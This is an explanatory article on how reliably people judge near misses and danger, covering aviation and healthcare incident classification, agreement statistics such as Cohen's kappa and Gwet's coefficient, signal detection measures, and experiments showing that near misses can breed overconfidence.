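# How reliably people judge that a system is nearing danger

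## Near misses, danger labels and how agreement is measured

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing within a few metres of each other, or a pharmacist catching a wrong dose before the patient swallows it. Industries with few accidents study near misses because they have little else to learn from, but someone has to decide which events count. Pilots, air traffic controllers and hospital reviewers make such decisions, as do workers who grade the replies of AI chatbots, people who watch a robot and stop it before it hits something, and staff at AI companies who judge whether a new model is close to a dangerous capability. These people may agree with one another and still be wrong, so deciding how far to rely on them requires evidence about both whether they agree and whether they are right.

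Safety engineers separate near misses from precursors. A precursor is a state or event that makes a later accident more likely, whether or not harm was close. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete accident sequence, in which one more precursor would have led to the accident. The Academy's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) defines "precursor" broadly, as any condition, event or sequence leading up to an accident, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word only for events above a set level of severity. Hospitals also distinguish near misses from "no-harm incidents". As'ad's *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (2026) includes this distinction in a scheme based on international definitions, and reviewers also record whether the event reached the patient. If a patient swallows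 the wrong pill without ill effect, a hospital would therefore not count it as a near miss, though most people would.

A near collision over a remote part of China on 28 June 1999 involved both a precursor and a near miss. Greenwell, Knight and Strunk, in *Risk-based Classification of Incidents*, recount how maintenance work had damaged the avionics of a Korean Air Cargo Boeing 747, so that its collision avoidance system computed an altitude 2,400 feet too high. The damage was a precursor, and would have been one even if the aircraft had met no other traffic. A British Airways 747 with 419 people aboard was coming the other way, 2,000 feet above, and the faulty system instructed the Korean Air pilot to climb. The region had no air traffic control, and the weather hid each aircraft from the other. The near miss occurred when they passed within 600 feet of each other.

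A danger label is a person's recorded judgment that a state, event or output is unsafe or close to unsafe, and a rater is anyone who gives one. The label can be a tick in a box, a score from 1 to 5, or an incident report. An event can also go unlabeled. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, mentions a near miss over La Guardia Airport that controllers never reported because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. A count of reports cannot distinguish that event from an uneventful flight. Engineers also train safety classifiers (models that flag or block unsafe states, actions or text) on danger labels, so any flaws in the labels become part of the training data.

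### What a rater is rating

Suppose two light aircraft pass 50 feet apart and both land safely, and three people score the danger from 1 to 5. The first gives it a 5 because 50 feet is very close for aircraft in flight. The second has read that the overtaking pilot had the other aircraft in sight for a full minute and chose the gap deliberately, though foolishly. A collision was therefore never likely, so this rater gives it a 2. The third gives it a 3 because only four people were aboard in all, far fewer than two airliners would carry. A statistician who compares the scores will record three raters in disagreement, though none of them has made a mistake. The first rated how close harm came, the second how likely it was beforehand, and the third how bad it would have been.

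Official scales often leave the same ambiguity. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics prints a US hazard scale for near midair collisions. A near miss is "critical" if chance, rather than any act of the pilot, prevented the collision, with a separation of less than 100 feet as a guide. It is "potential" if a collision would probably have followed had neither pilot acted, usually at less than 500 feet. If one of the pilots in the 50-foot pass had swerved, the near miss would be critical by distance but potential by cause, and two conscientious raters could defend either label.

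Whether a near miss counts as "critical" can depend on how distance is measured. On the night of 22 January 2026, a Cessna 172 with an instructor and a student aboard and a Cirrus SR22 with a pilot and three passengers both had clearance to circle central Melbourne at 2,100 feet, according to ATSB's *Near collision involving Cessna 172S, VH-KOJ, and Cirrus SR22, VH-XC5* (2026), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators. Australian Aviation's *Cirrus and Cessna almost collided in January, says ATSB* (2026) reports that the Cirrus passed 46 metres behind the Cessna and 99 feet below it. The vertical separation is just inside the American guide figure of 100 feet for "critical", but the straight-line distance is about 180 feet, well outside it.

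The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines an event as a near midair collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other with a possibility of collision, or if a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The British Airways encounter, at 600 feet, would not meet the distance criterion but would qualify on the crew's report. The copilot later said that the other jet's fuselage had filled his windshield, and Greenwell and colleagues add that every barrier against a midair collision had already failed by then. A rater who goes by distance would have to call this less dangerous than two training aircraft 50 feet apart with the pilots watching each other, which is hard to argue.

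A cleaner approach is to ask the questions separately. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a method based on two questions. If this event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident? A matrix converts the answers into a risk value between 1 and 2,500. Distance matters only as a clue to whether anything other than luck was left to prevent the accident. ICAO concedes that judging the barriers remains partly subjective. The severity question is also easy to misread. ICAO wants the most credible outcome and warns that this differs from the worst one, whereas As'ad has reviewers score the worst reasonable outcome if nobody had intercepted the error. If two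 airliners nearly touch wingtips while taxiing, for example, the credible outcome is damage to the aircraft, while the worst reasonable one may be a fire.

People may not judge an event's closeness independently of its severity, even when a form asks about the two separately. Teigen and Kanten (2015), in *A magnitude effect in judgments of subjective closeness*, found that people describe a highly severe event as closer than a less severe one, whether the closeness is in space, in time or in how nearly something happened.

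### Checking a label against the facts

Investigators can often check the distance between the aircraft from radar or satellite positions, and they can count the people aboard. They can't check the likelihood of a collision in the same way. If both aircraft land safely, the encounter adds nothing to the accident statistics, whether the chance of collision was 1 in 2 or 1 in 1,000.

Even a hundred safe passes can be weak evidence of how dangerous such passes are. If passes of a certain kind end in collision 1 time in 100, a run of 100 without a collision would still happen 37% of the time. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, such a run would happen 90% of the time. A hundred safe passes therefore favour the smaller figure by only about 2.5 to 1, though the two dangers differ tenfold. This calculation also assumes that all the passes are of the same kind, and deciding what counts as the same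 kind is itself a judgment about danger.

Engineers can instead calculate the probability of an accident given a precursor, using a model that breaks the system into parts. The National Academy of Engineering committee cautions that such estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, for instance that two failures are independent when they are not. The probability can also depend on facts that a rater may not expect. British Airways officials said that their aircraft would probably have hit the Korean one if both had carried the more precise satellite navigation then coming into use, because accurate navigation puts oncoming aircraft on exactly the same line. A rater who did not know this would misjudge the odds, and the outcome would not correct the error. People can measure likelihood by counting accidents only if they can replay the situation many times, as in a simulator, and the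 result is only as good as the simulator.

Because the truth is often unknown, researchers usually compare raters with one another. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, a comparison of agreement measures, gives the standard terms, which are reliability for agreement between raters and validity for agreement between a rater and a gold standard. Reliability can be high even when validity is poor. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, point out that two examiners can give the same grades after misreading the same guideline in the same way.

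A related distinction is between noise, the unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case, and bias, error that leans the same way across cases or raters. Suppose replays of an encounter would show a 10% chance of collision. One panel of five estimates 2, 5, 10, 13 and 20%, while every member of another panel estimates 3%. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the estimates, so it is 0 + 39.6 for the first panel and 49 + 0 for the second. The unanimous panel has the larger error, but researchers who didn't know the true chance of collision would prefer it because its members agree. Adding raters would not fix its error, since averaging over more raters reduces noise but not a shared bias.

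(Writers on agreement statistics, Kowalska and colleagues among them, also use "bias" for lopsided disagreement, where one rater says yes and the other no far more often than the reverse. That pattern shows that the two lean differently. It does not show which of them leans away from the truth.)

"Latent class" models estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone, and Kowalska and colleagues recommend them when the aim is to measure accuracy. Two raters giving yes-or-no labels to a single set of cases don't provide enough data for this. Their labels yield three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the base rate (the share of all cases that are truly dangerous) and two error rates for each rater. The analyst therefore has to add raters, populations or assumptions. Analysts usually assume that raters err independently, which is false if the raters share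 a misreading of the guideline.

### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. Its weakness is that people who guess agree too. Two coins, tossed together, match half the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. pₑ is the share of cases that rater A labels dangerous times the share that rater B labels dangerous, plus the same product for "safe". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance. Several authors have published scales that describe ranges of kappa with words such as "slight" or "almost perfect", but Kowalska and colleagues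 regard the cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement instead of agreement. It also handles any number of raters, cases that some raters skipped, and ordered or numerical scales, where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between raters or random error.

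### Ability and readiness

None of these coefficients separates a rater who cannot tell danger from safety from one who can but hesitates to say so. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the early 1950s, does. In its basic form each case produces an impression of danger in the rater. Dangerous cases produce stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the rater says "danger" whenever the impression passes some personal cut-off. A miss is a dangerous case labelled safe, a false alarm is a safe case labelled dangerous, and the hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that the rater catches. Two numbers then describe the rater:

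d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The statistic d′ measures ability and is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The statistic c measures readiness to say "danger". It is 0 for a neutral cut-off and positive for a rater who is reluctant to say it.

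A rater who misses 30% of dangerous states and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones has a d′ of 0.52 + 2.05, or about 2.58, which is respectable, and a c of about 0.76, which indicates some reluctance to flag. Among 10,000 states, of which 100 are dangerous, this rater would have 70 hits and 198 false alarms. A second rater with the same d′ and a neutral cut-off would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous states but raise about 980 false alarms. A third with the same d′ who flags only 0.2% of safe states would catch 38 and raise 20 false alarms. Although all three distinguish dangerous from safe states equally well, they would disagree about hundreds of states.

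Where the cut-off should be depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. An impression exactly at our first rater's cut-off is about seven times as likely to come from a dangerous state as from a safe one. Since there are 99 safe states for every dangerous one, a state that is only just flagged has about a 7% chance of being dangerous. Flagging it makes sense if a miss does at least 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easily true for aircraft but perhaps not for a moderator of rude messages. The National Academy of Engineering committee describes the same trade-off for whole reporting systems, where a threshold set too high leaves significant events unreported and one set too low may overwhelm the people who read the reports with false alarms.

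### Ten thousand states

Now let two such raters label the same 10,000 states, 1% of them dangerous. Each misses 30% of the dangerous states and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, and they err independently: on a state of either kind, one rater's error makes the other's no more likely. Of the 100 dangerous states, both raters flag 49 (0.7 × 0.7), exactly one of them flags 42, and neither flags 9. Of the 9,900 safe states, both flag about 4, exactly one flags 388, and neither flags 9,508. Added up:

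| | B says "danger" | B says "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says "danger"** | 53 | 215 | 268 |
| **A says "safe"** | 215 | 9,517 | 9,732 |
| **Total** | 268 | 9,732 | 10,000 |

They agree on 53 + 9,517 states, or 95.7%. Chance agreement is 0.0268² + 0.9732², or 94.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.957 − 0.948) / (1 − 0.948), or about 0.18 with unrounded figures, which counts as "slight" agreement on one popular scale.

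The agreement is high because nearly all the states are safe and both raters nearly always say so. If two people each flagged 268 states at random, without looking at them, they would agree 94.8% of the time. Skill could add at most 5.2 percentage points to that, and our raters add 0.9. They agree much less about which states to flag. A false-alarm rate of 2% produces 198 false alarms among the 9,900 safe states, nearly three times the 70 dangerous states that each rater catches, and independent raters' false alarms mostly fall on different states.

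For two raters with identical error rates the whole dependence fits in one line: κ = p(1 − p)(H − F)² / q(1 − q), where p is the base rate, H the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and q the share of states that each rater flags. As danger becomes rarer the numerator shrinks towards zero. The denominator does not, because q cannot fall below F. Here are the same two raters at four base rates:

| Share of states truly dangerous | Raw agreement | Kappa | When one rater flags a state, the other does too |
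|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.0% | 0.50 | 68% |
| 10% | 92.3% | 0.52 | 56% |
| 1% | 95.7% | 0.18 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 96.0% | 0.02 | 4% |

The raters' ability is the same in every row. Kowalska and colleagues show the same effect with real examinations, in which two veterinary ophthalmologists decided whether dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but only one of those agreements was a no, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the 53 agreements into 27 yeses and 26 noes and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

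Kappa also depends on whether the two raters make their errors independently. If both took the same training course and err on exactly the same states, kappa rises to 1, even though they still miss 30 of the 100 dangerous states and wrongly flag 198 safe ones.

Critics have objected since at least 1990 that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, which Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described that year as a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces the problem to outcomes that are very common, or to raters who strongly favour one label. Adding raters does not solve it, since *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* finds the same weakness in all kappa-like measures. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, set out the two main objections.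 The first is that raters may give most cases the same label because they correctly recognise that most cases are alike, and kappa subtracts this expertise as though it were luck. The second, which underlies the first, is that chance agreement is calculated as if both raters guessed on every case while keeping to their usual proportions, which hardly anyone does.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different model, in which raters get the easy cases right and guess at random on the hard ones. His formula for chance agreement is 2q(1 − q). For our two raters, this gives about 5% instead of 94.8%, and a coefficient of 0.955. Westover and colleagues show that Gwet's formula is inaccurate at moderate levels of agreement and derive a replacement that uses the observed rate of disagreement as the estimate of chance agreement. It also gives 0.955 here. A cruder adjustment, twice the raw agreement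 minus one, gives 0.91.

The same labels score 0.18 on kappa and 0.955 on Gwet's coefficient because the two make different assumptions about guessing. The critics are right that 0.18 understates these raters' skill. Of the 268 states that each rater flags, 70 (26%) are dangerous, compared with 1% of all states. Guessing would not produce that difference. But when danger is rare, a coefficient that starts from raw agreement, as the substitutes for kappa do, mostly measures how rarely people say "danger". If two people each flag 268 states at random, their kappa is 0, as it should be, but Gwet's coefficient is 0.945 and the cruder adjustment gives 0.90, only slightly below the scores of skilled raters.

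Kowalska and colleagues propose keeping kappa and reporting other figures with it, including the agreement on each label separately. For the label "danger", this agreement is twice the number of cases both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two raters. It is 20% for the skilled pair and under 3% for the pair who never looked.

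## Agreement among trained reviewers of incidents

General practitioners (GPs) who reviewed medical records from English prisons showed a pattern of agreement close to that of the two imaginary raters and their 10,000 states. McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, trained the GPs with lectures, panel discussions and example incidents. The GPs then read the records of 7,147 prisoners and reported any avoidable harm that healthcare had caused. On 3,447 cases that two GPs reviewed independently, they agreed 92.9% of the time about whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12.

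We can roughly reconstruct the labels from these two figures. If both GPs in a pair reported harm equally often, each reported it in about 145 cases. Both reported it in about 23 cases, and only one did in about 245. So when one GP reported harm, the other GP reading the same record also reported it about one time in six. Kappa cannot show whether, in the remaining cases, the second GP missed a harm or the first raised a false alarm.

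Two academic GPs on the study team, both with experience in patient safety, checked the reviewers' submissions. The team and the reviewers agreed on only 69.0% of 335 cases, yet kappa was higher, at 0.37, because harm was a serious possibility in far more of these cases. Often the reviewer had reported harm where the team saw poor care that had not hurt the patient. McFadzean and colleagues had deliberately set a low cut-off by asking reviewers to report anything suspicious, which explains some of these disagreements. The disagreements were still about whether an incident did harm or only could have.

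A smaller study found a much higher kappa for a similar judgment. *Patient safety in out-of-hours primary care* reports that two reviewers checked 50 records for potentially unsafe care and agreed on 98.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.00). The interval is wide because so few records were flagged. Only one set of labels fits the agreement and kappa: both reviewers flagged two records, one of them flagged a third, and neither flagged the other 47. If they had split over one of the two records they both flagged, kappa would have dropped to about 0.48. Across all 1,145 records, the reviewers flagged 56 potential incidents, and a panel of physicians rejected 29 of them, even though the reviewers had rarely disagreed with each other. Some rejections are expected after a first screening, and the panel could be wrong too.

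Reviewers in both studies had to decide whether care had harmed or endangered a patient. Reviewers may also have to name the type or cause of an incident, or grade the harm that occurred or could have occurred, and a single reliability figure may not show which of these judgments they found hard. *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, a review of Dutch medical records, reports kappas of 0.58 for whether a preventable adverse event had occurred, 0.64 for its type, 0.74 for its cause and 0.63 for the severity of the harm. Kappas for questions with different numbers of possible answers are only loosely comparable, so the order of these figures may not reflect which judgments were hardest.

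### Naming the type and the cause

Mikkelsen, Thommesen and Andersen (2013), in *Validating the Danish adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification*, asked 33 hospital safety managers to classify 58 real incident reports. The managers could choose from 29 types, such as "medication" or "fall", and could assign more than one to a report. Their only preparation was a short written guide and two worked examples. Kappa averaged 0.51 across the reports and ranged from 0.19 to 0.80.

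The managers agreed most about two electrical failures. One was a 20-minute power cut in which the back-up supply also failed. Twenty-six managers filed it under buildings and infrastructure, and no more than two chose any other single type. They agreed far less about a report that recorded little more than a missing order for a chest X-ray, which they filed under 11 different types. Mikkelsen and colleagues thought the text justified only four of these, and suspected that raters tend to imagine missing details when a report is brief.

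Reviewers agreed more on longer reports. An extra 80 words was associated with an increase of almost 0.10 in the intraclass correlation (ICC), which was nearly identical to kappa in this study. But nobody tested the same incident at two lengths, so the longer reports may also have described incidents that were easier to classify.

The wording of the categories mattered at least as much. Kappa was 1.00 for suicide, 0.94 for falls and 0.83 for medication, which raters can recognise from a plain fact in the report. It was 0.31 for "resources and organization", a type so broad that at least one manager applied it to 56 of the 58 reports. For the leftover "other" types it was close to zero. How managers rated their experience with the previous classification system was unrelated to how well they agreed.

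Practice on shared cases may help more than experience. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers using the same World Health Organization scheme classified 20 investigations together and then 40 separately, reaching a kappa of 0.95 on the main type of incident. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, two other researchers discussed 300 reports until they agreed, then reached 0.73 on a sample of the remaining ones. Both pairs had an easier task than the Danish managers because the researchers compared only one main type per report. People who discuss dozens of cases together also learn each other's conventions. Their kappa measures how consistently they apply those conventions, and a third person with the same handbook might classify the cases quite differently.

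The evidence conflicts most over HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories, such as "decision error" and "inadequate supervision", and groups these into four tiers that run from the operator's own acts up to the organisation. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, tested safety professionals at the end of a training course and found good agreement. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists in a military setting and found little. Ergai's dissertation sets the two results side by side:

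| Study | Coders | Training | What they coded | Agreement on category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai | 125 safety professionals | Two-day course | 95 short statements | 68.7% |
| Olsen | 4 air traffic controllers | Self-paced workbook | Findings from 14 incident reports | 36.1% |
| Olsen | 3 human-factors specialists | Self-paced workbook | Findings from 14 incident reports | 34.5% |

With 19 categories to choose from, chance agreement adds little to these percentages. Ergai's coders had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for the categories and 0.79 for the four broader tiers.

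The two studies differed in material as well as training. Ergai took each statement from a real accident report, tried the statements out on ten graduate students, and then simplified those that were vague or combined two causes. Olsen's coders had to read whole incident reports, but a researcher had already picked out the causes for them, so difficulty in finding causes cannot explain their low agreement. Olsen attributes the low agreement partly to HFACS itself and partly to how real organisations report incidents. The specialists did no better than the controllers, which suggests that a background in human factors does not replace practice with the scheme, although a group of three is too small to settle the point.

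Coders disagreed even about Ergai's tidied statements. One statement described a construction worker who smoked marijuana at work without top management's knowledge. Half the coders called this an exceptional violation, while nearly a third classified it under the worker's mental or physiological state. Ergai attributes this to the second group coding the effect of the drug instead of the act of smoking it. When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, they chose the same category as before only 78% of the time.

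O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, tested a military version of HFACS that adds 147 detailed codes. In the study, 123 naval aviators training as safety officers each analysed one of two real mishaps. They agreed well on which codes did not apply, but much of that agreement was easy to reach because nearly everyone can leave out an irrelevant code. For a yes-or-no choice, O'Connor's agreement statistic depends only on how unevenly the raters split, and it reaches the required 0.6 when about 89% of them give the same answer. Across the two mishaps, none of the 17 codes selected by at least half of the raters reached 0.6.

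O'Connor also compared the aviators' choices with a reference answer agreed on by two psychologists, who had selected 47 codes across the two mishaps. The aviators agreed with the psychologists significantly more often than chance on 15 of these codes, and significantly less often than chance on 17. Where most aviators left out a code that the psychologists considered a cause, the aviators' agreement with one another did not show that they were right. The psychologists could also have been wrong, since the reference answer was only the consensus of two people.

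*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Reliability was higher when coders had more training and when researchers kept closer to the original scheme. Wiegmann and Shappell developed the scheme, known as HFACS, and also co-wrote *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the 125-coder study. In a 2017 letter, Burnham, who worked at the US Air Force Safety Center but was giving a personal view, objected that the data were too limited to support the scheme. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding its minor ground mishaps in October 2015 because the Defense Department's version was unreliable.

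The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Defense Department's version departs from the original in a way that Cohen and colleagues associate with lower reliability. The highest figures in Ergai's survey of earlier work, kappas of 0.93 to 0.95, come from small groups of raters who coded the causes of military aviation accidents in the scheme's early years. Kappas in the first of those military studies were only 0.65 to 0.70, and Ergai thinks better category definitions probably explain the rise. Ergai's own coders had just taken a course and sorted clean, single statements. An organisation whose staff learn from a workbook and code ordinary incident reports has more reason to expect results like Olsen's.

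### Grading the harm that occurred

In *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues (2023) tested the same people before and after training. Comparisons between studies cannot isolate the effect of training, because the raters and cases also differ. In each of four neonatal intensive care units, in Belgium, Japan, Canada and the United States, two observers independently graded 30 adverse events on a five-point scale from mild to death, guided only by a generic table from cancer trials. They then took a 30-minute training module and graded 30 new events with a scale written for newborns. The ICC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, and the share of events given exactly the same grade by both observers from 56% to 63%.

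This small overall change combines two large changes in opposite directions. The new scale has specific criteria for 35 common conditions. For apnoea, a pause in breathing, the mildest grade is for a pause that stops by itself, and a baby who needs urgent intubation gets the grade "life-threatening". On events with such criteria, the ICC rose from 0.65 to 0.80. On all other events, observers had to use general wording, such as whether a change in care was "minor" or "major", and the ICC fell from 0.70 to 0.32. Exact agreement on these events rose a little, but more of the remaining disagreements were two grades wide, and the ICC penalises wide gaps heavily.

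Salaets and colleagues report that the overall gain of 0.03 was statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with their planning estimate that 120 events would give a confidence interval for the ICC of just under 0.25, and the gain could easily be chance. The gain on events with specific criteria is five times as large and easier to believe, but the fall on events without such criteria is based on only 34 events after training. The events also differed between the two phases, so the second set may have been easier or harder to grade.

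Specific criteria help because they replace an impression with something an observer can look up, such as whether anyone intubated the baby. But the grade still depends on the judgment of whoever decided to intubate. A unit that intubates early will give the same pause in breathing a worse grade than a unit that waits, yet two observers from the early unit will agree perfectly. Both observers in each pair worked at the same centre, and Salaets and colleagues warn that people who work closely together may share intuitions that people with another background would not.

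General safety training seems to do little to help reviewers agree on harm. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, gave nine written scenarios to 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals. Nearly all of the nurses had received patient-safety training, mostly through lectures and brochures, but only 14% had practised on cases. Kappa for the degree of harm was 0.21. Lee and colleagues contrast this with kappas of 0.45 and 0.48 from two earlier studies that used a different scale. In one of those studies, the raters were quality, risk and safety managers.

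The nurses disagreed most visibly where a scenario left the outcome unclear. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm, and 103 chose "sentinel event", the level for errors that may have contributed to a death. A mislabelled specimen can lead to a repeat test or to the wrong operation, so some nurses may have graded the harm the scenario described while others graded the harm that might follow.

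### Grading the harm that could have occurred

Few studies test how well reviewers grade potential harm, although this is the task closest to judging nearness to danger. Some harm scales do not record potential harm at all. In *Getting the whole story*, which compares patients' complaints with staff reports, two coders graded the harm in 101 patient reports with a weighted kappa of 0.63. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that counts wide disagreements more heavily than narrow ones. The coders entered near misses as "no harm", so an overdose that a nurse stopped at the last moment would receive the same code as a trivial slip. The 0.63 does not show whether the coders could tell the two apart.

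The scale that Lee and colleagues used has two levels for near misses, one for circumstances that could cause an error and one for an error that never reached the patient. Of the 287 nurses, 64 (22%) chose one of these levels for a medicine given at the wrong time. This was wrong by the scale's definitions, because the patient had received the medicine. These nurses may have been using "near miss" in its everyday sense, for a mistake that caused no harm.

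Mirza, Deyo and colleagues (2006), in *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, come closest to a direct test. They collected every event during treatment that could have harmed the patient, whether or not it did. Four reviewers (an orthopaedic surgeon, two neurosurgeons and an anaesthesiologist) trained together for three hours and then independently coded 141 events from short narratives. Kappa was 0.35 for the main cause, which reviewers chose from 18 categories. It was above 0.60 for only four categories: technical error, communication failure, systems failure and no error. Weighted kappa was 0.44 for whether the event was preventable.

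The reviewers graded severity on two scales. One followed the policy of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and by design does not separate actual harm from potential harm. Weighted kappa on this scale was 0.33. The other was an 11-point score that Mirza and colleagues had developed to keep actual and potential effects separate. The ICC on this score was 0.74. Because the same people graded the same events on both scales, this is the best available evidence for asking about the two kinds of harm separately, as the aviation method does with its two questions. But the gap between 0.33 and 0.74 overstates what is known about the benefit, because the two figures are different statistics from scales of different lengths. The 0.74 also covers the whole score, so agreement on potential harm alone could be lower.

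Reviewers can only grade events that someone has noticed. Mirza and colleagues had research staff read the medical records every day, which uncovered 92.6% of the 172 events recorded in the study's first six months. The surgeons reported 18.3%. The staff assigned to record events on the daily ward rounds also missed most of them, and Mirza and colleagues suggest that these staff did not always hear about things such as near misses.

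## Experiments on how people judge near misses

Reviewers who agree about an incident may all be making the same error. An experiment can detect a shared error even if nobody knows how dangerous the event was. The experimenter writes two versions of a story, with the same decisions and the same risk but different endings, and gives each version to a different group. If one group rates the decisions as better or the danger as lower, the ending must have swayed at least one of the groups.

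### A near miss rated as a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, including not to investigate a possible design flaw. The mission succeeded in one version and failed in another, and in a third the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed.

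Participants would have rated all three managers alike if they had judged only the decisions, and would have placed the lucky manager nearer to the one who failed if they had judged how close the mission came to disaster. They seem instead to have treated the near miss as a success because nothing was lost. They may have seen some difference between luck and success, but any difference was small compared with the gap between either one and failure.

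Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses also change people's choices. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to risk damage to its wheels. Student participants earned payoffs that depended on the results. Everyone received the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices and felt safer, although its members had not necessarily lowered their estimates of the probability of failure. Danger ratings on a form may therefore pick up the bias even if probability estimates do not.

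The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, later studied near misses with hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes how about 100 MBA students and people with an interest in risk decided whether to buy flood insurance for a new home in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about past near misses, one heard of a near miss the previous year, and one heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people told of near misses bought less insurance, and some bought none. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters responded the same way as the general public, and a second study found a similar pattern in decisions to evacuate.

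The direction of this result is more certain than its size. With about 33 people in each group, the difference between two groups in the share who buy insurance could be off by as much as 24 percentage points either way. It would also be hard to tell from a study of that size whether three near misses reassure people more than one does.

### When a near miss is good news

Feeling safer after a near miss is not always a mistake, but it is one when the near miss is evidence that the hazard is common. Suppose a homeowner knows that half of all storms will flood the house, but does not know whether storms arrive in 20% of years or only 2%, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of a flood in any year is then 5.5%. If a storm arrives and the house stays dry, the homeowner should raise that estimate to about 9.2%, because a storm without a flood is ten times as likely if the higher storm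 rate is the true one.

Suppose the homeowner knows that storms arrive in 20% of years but not how sturdy the house is. The house floods in either 80% or 20% of storms, again equally likely, so the estimated chance of a flood in a year is 10%. After a near miss, in which a storm leaves the house dry, the estimate falls to 6.4%. If the homeowner already knows both how often storms arrive and how often they flood the house, a near miss should not change the estimate.

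Dillon and Tinsley count an event as a near miss only if chance helped to avert the harm, so a swerve that owed nothing to luck would not qualify. This narrower definition makes their participants' reaction an error. Unlike the homeowner in the second example, who learns something about the house, the participants learned only that someone had been lucky. ASIS International quotes the researchers' explanation that people take good fortune as a sign of resilience. Reviewers of real incidents have a harder task because they usually have to work out for themselves whether luck or an effective barrier prevented the accident.

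### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. This held for people with different amounts of experience with the hazards.

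Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two kinds of near miss "resilient" and "vulnerable". A report that a hurricane passed over a house without damaging it suggests resilience, but adding that a tree fell a metre from the bedroom suggests vulnerability. Dillon believes such details mainly change how bad people imagine the consequences to be, rather than how likely they think a disaster is. But the fallen tree is also extra information about the storm, and people's choices could change partly as a sensible response to it, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of wording.

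*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) found a limit to the reassuring effect of near misses. It pooled seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates played a computer game of 400 rounds, earning points in each round by choosing a house in one of three villages. One village was safe. In each of the other two, any given house was hit by a disaster in 0.9% of rounds, but one village had rare disasters that hit nearly every house, while the other had disasters ten times as often that hit about a tenth as many houses. The odds were always on the screen. After a near miss, in which neighbouring houses turned black on the map but the player's own survived, players were slightly more likely to move to reduce their risk. Players whose own house had been hit moved much more.

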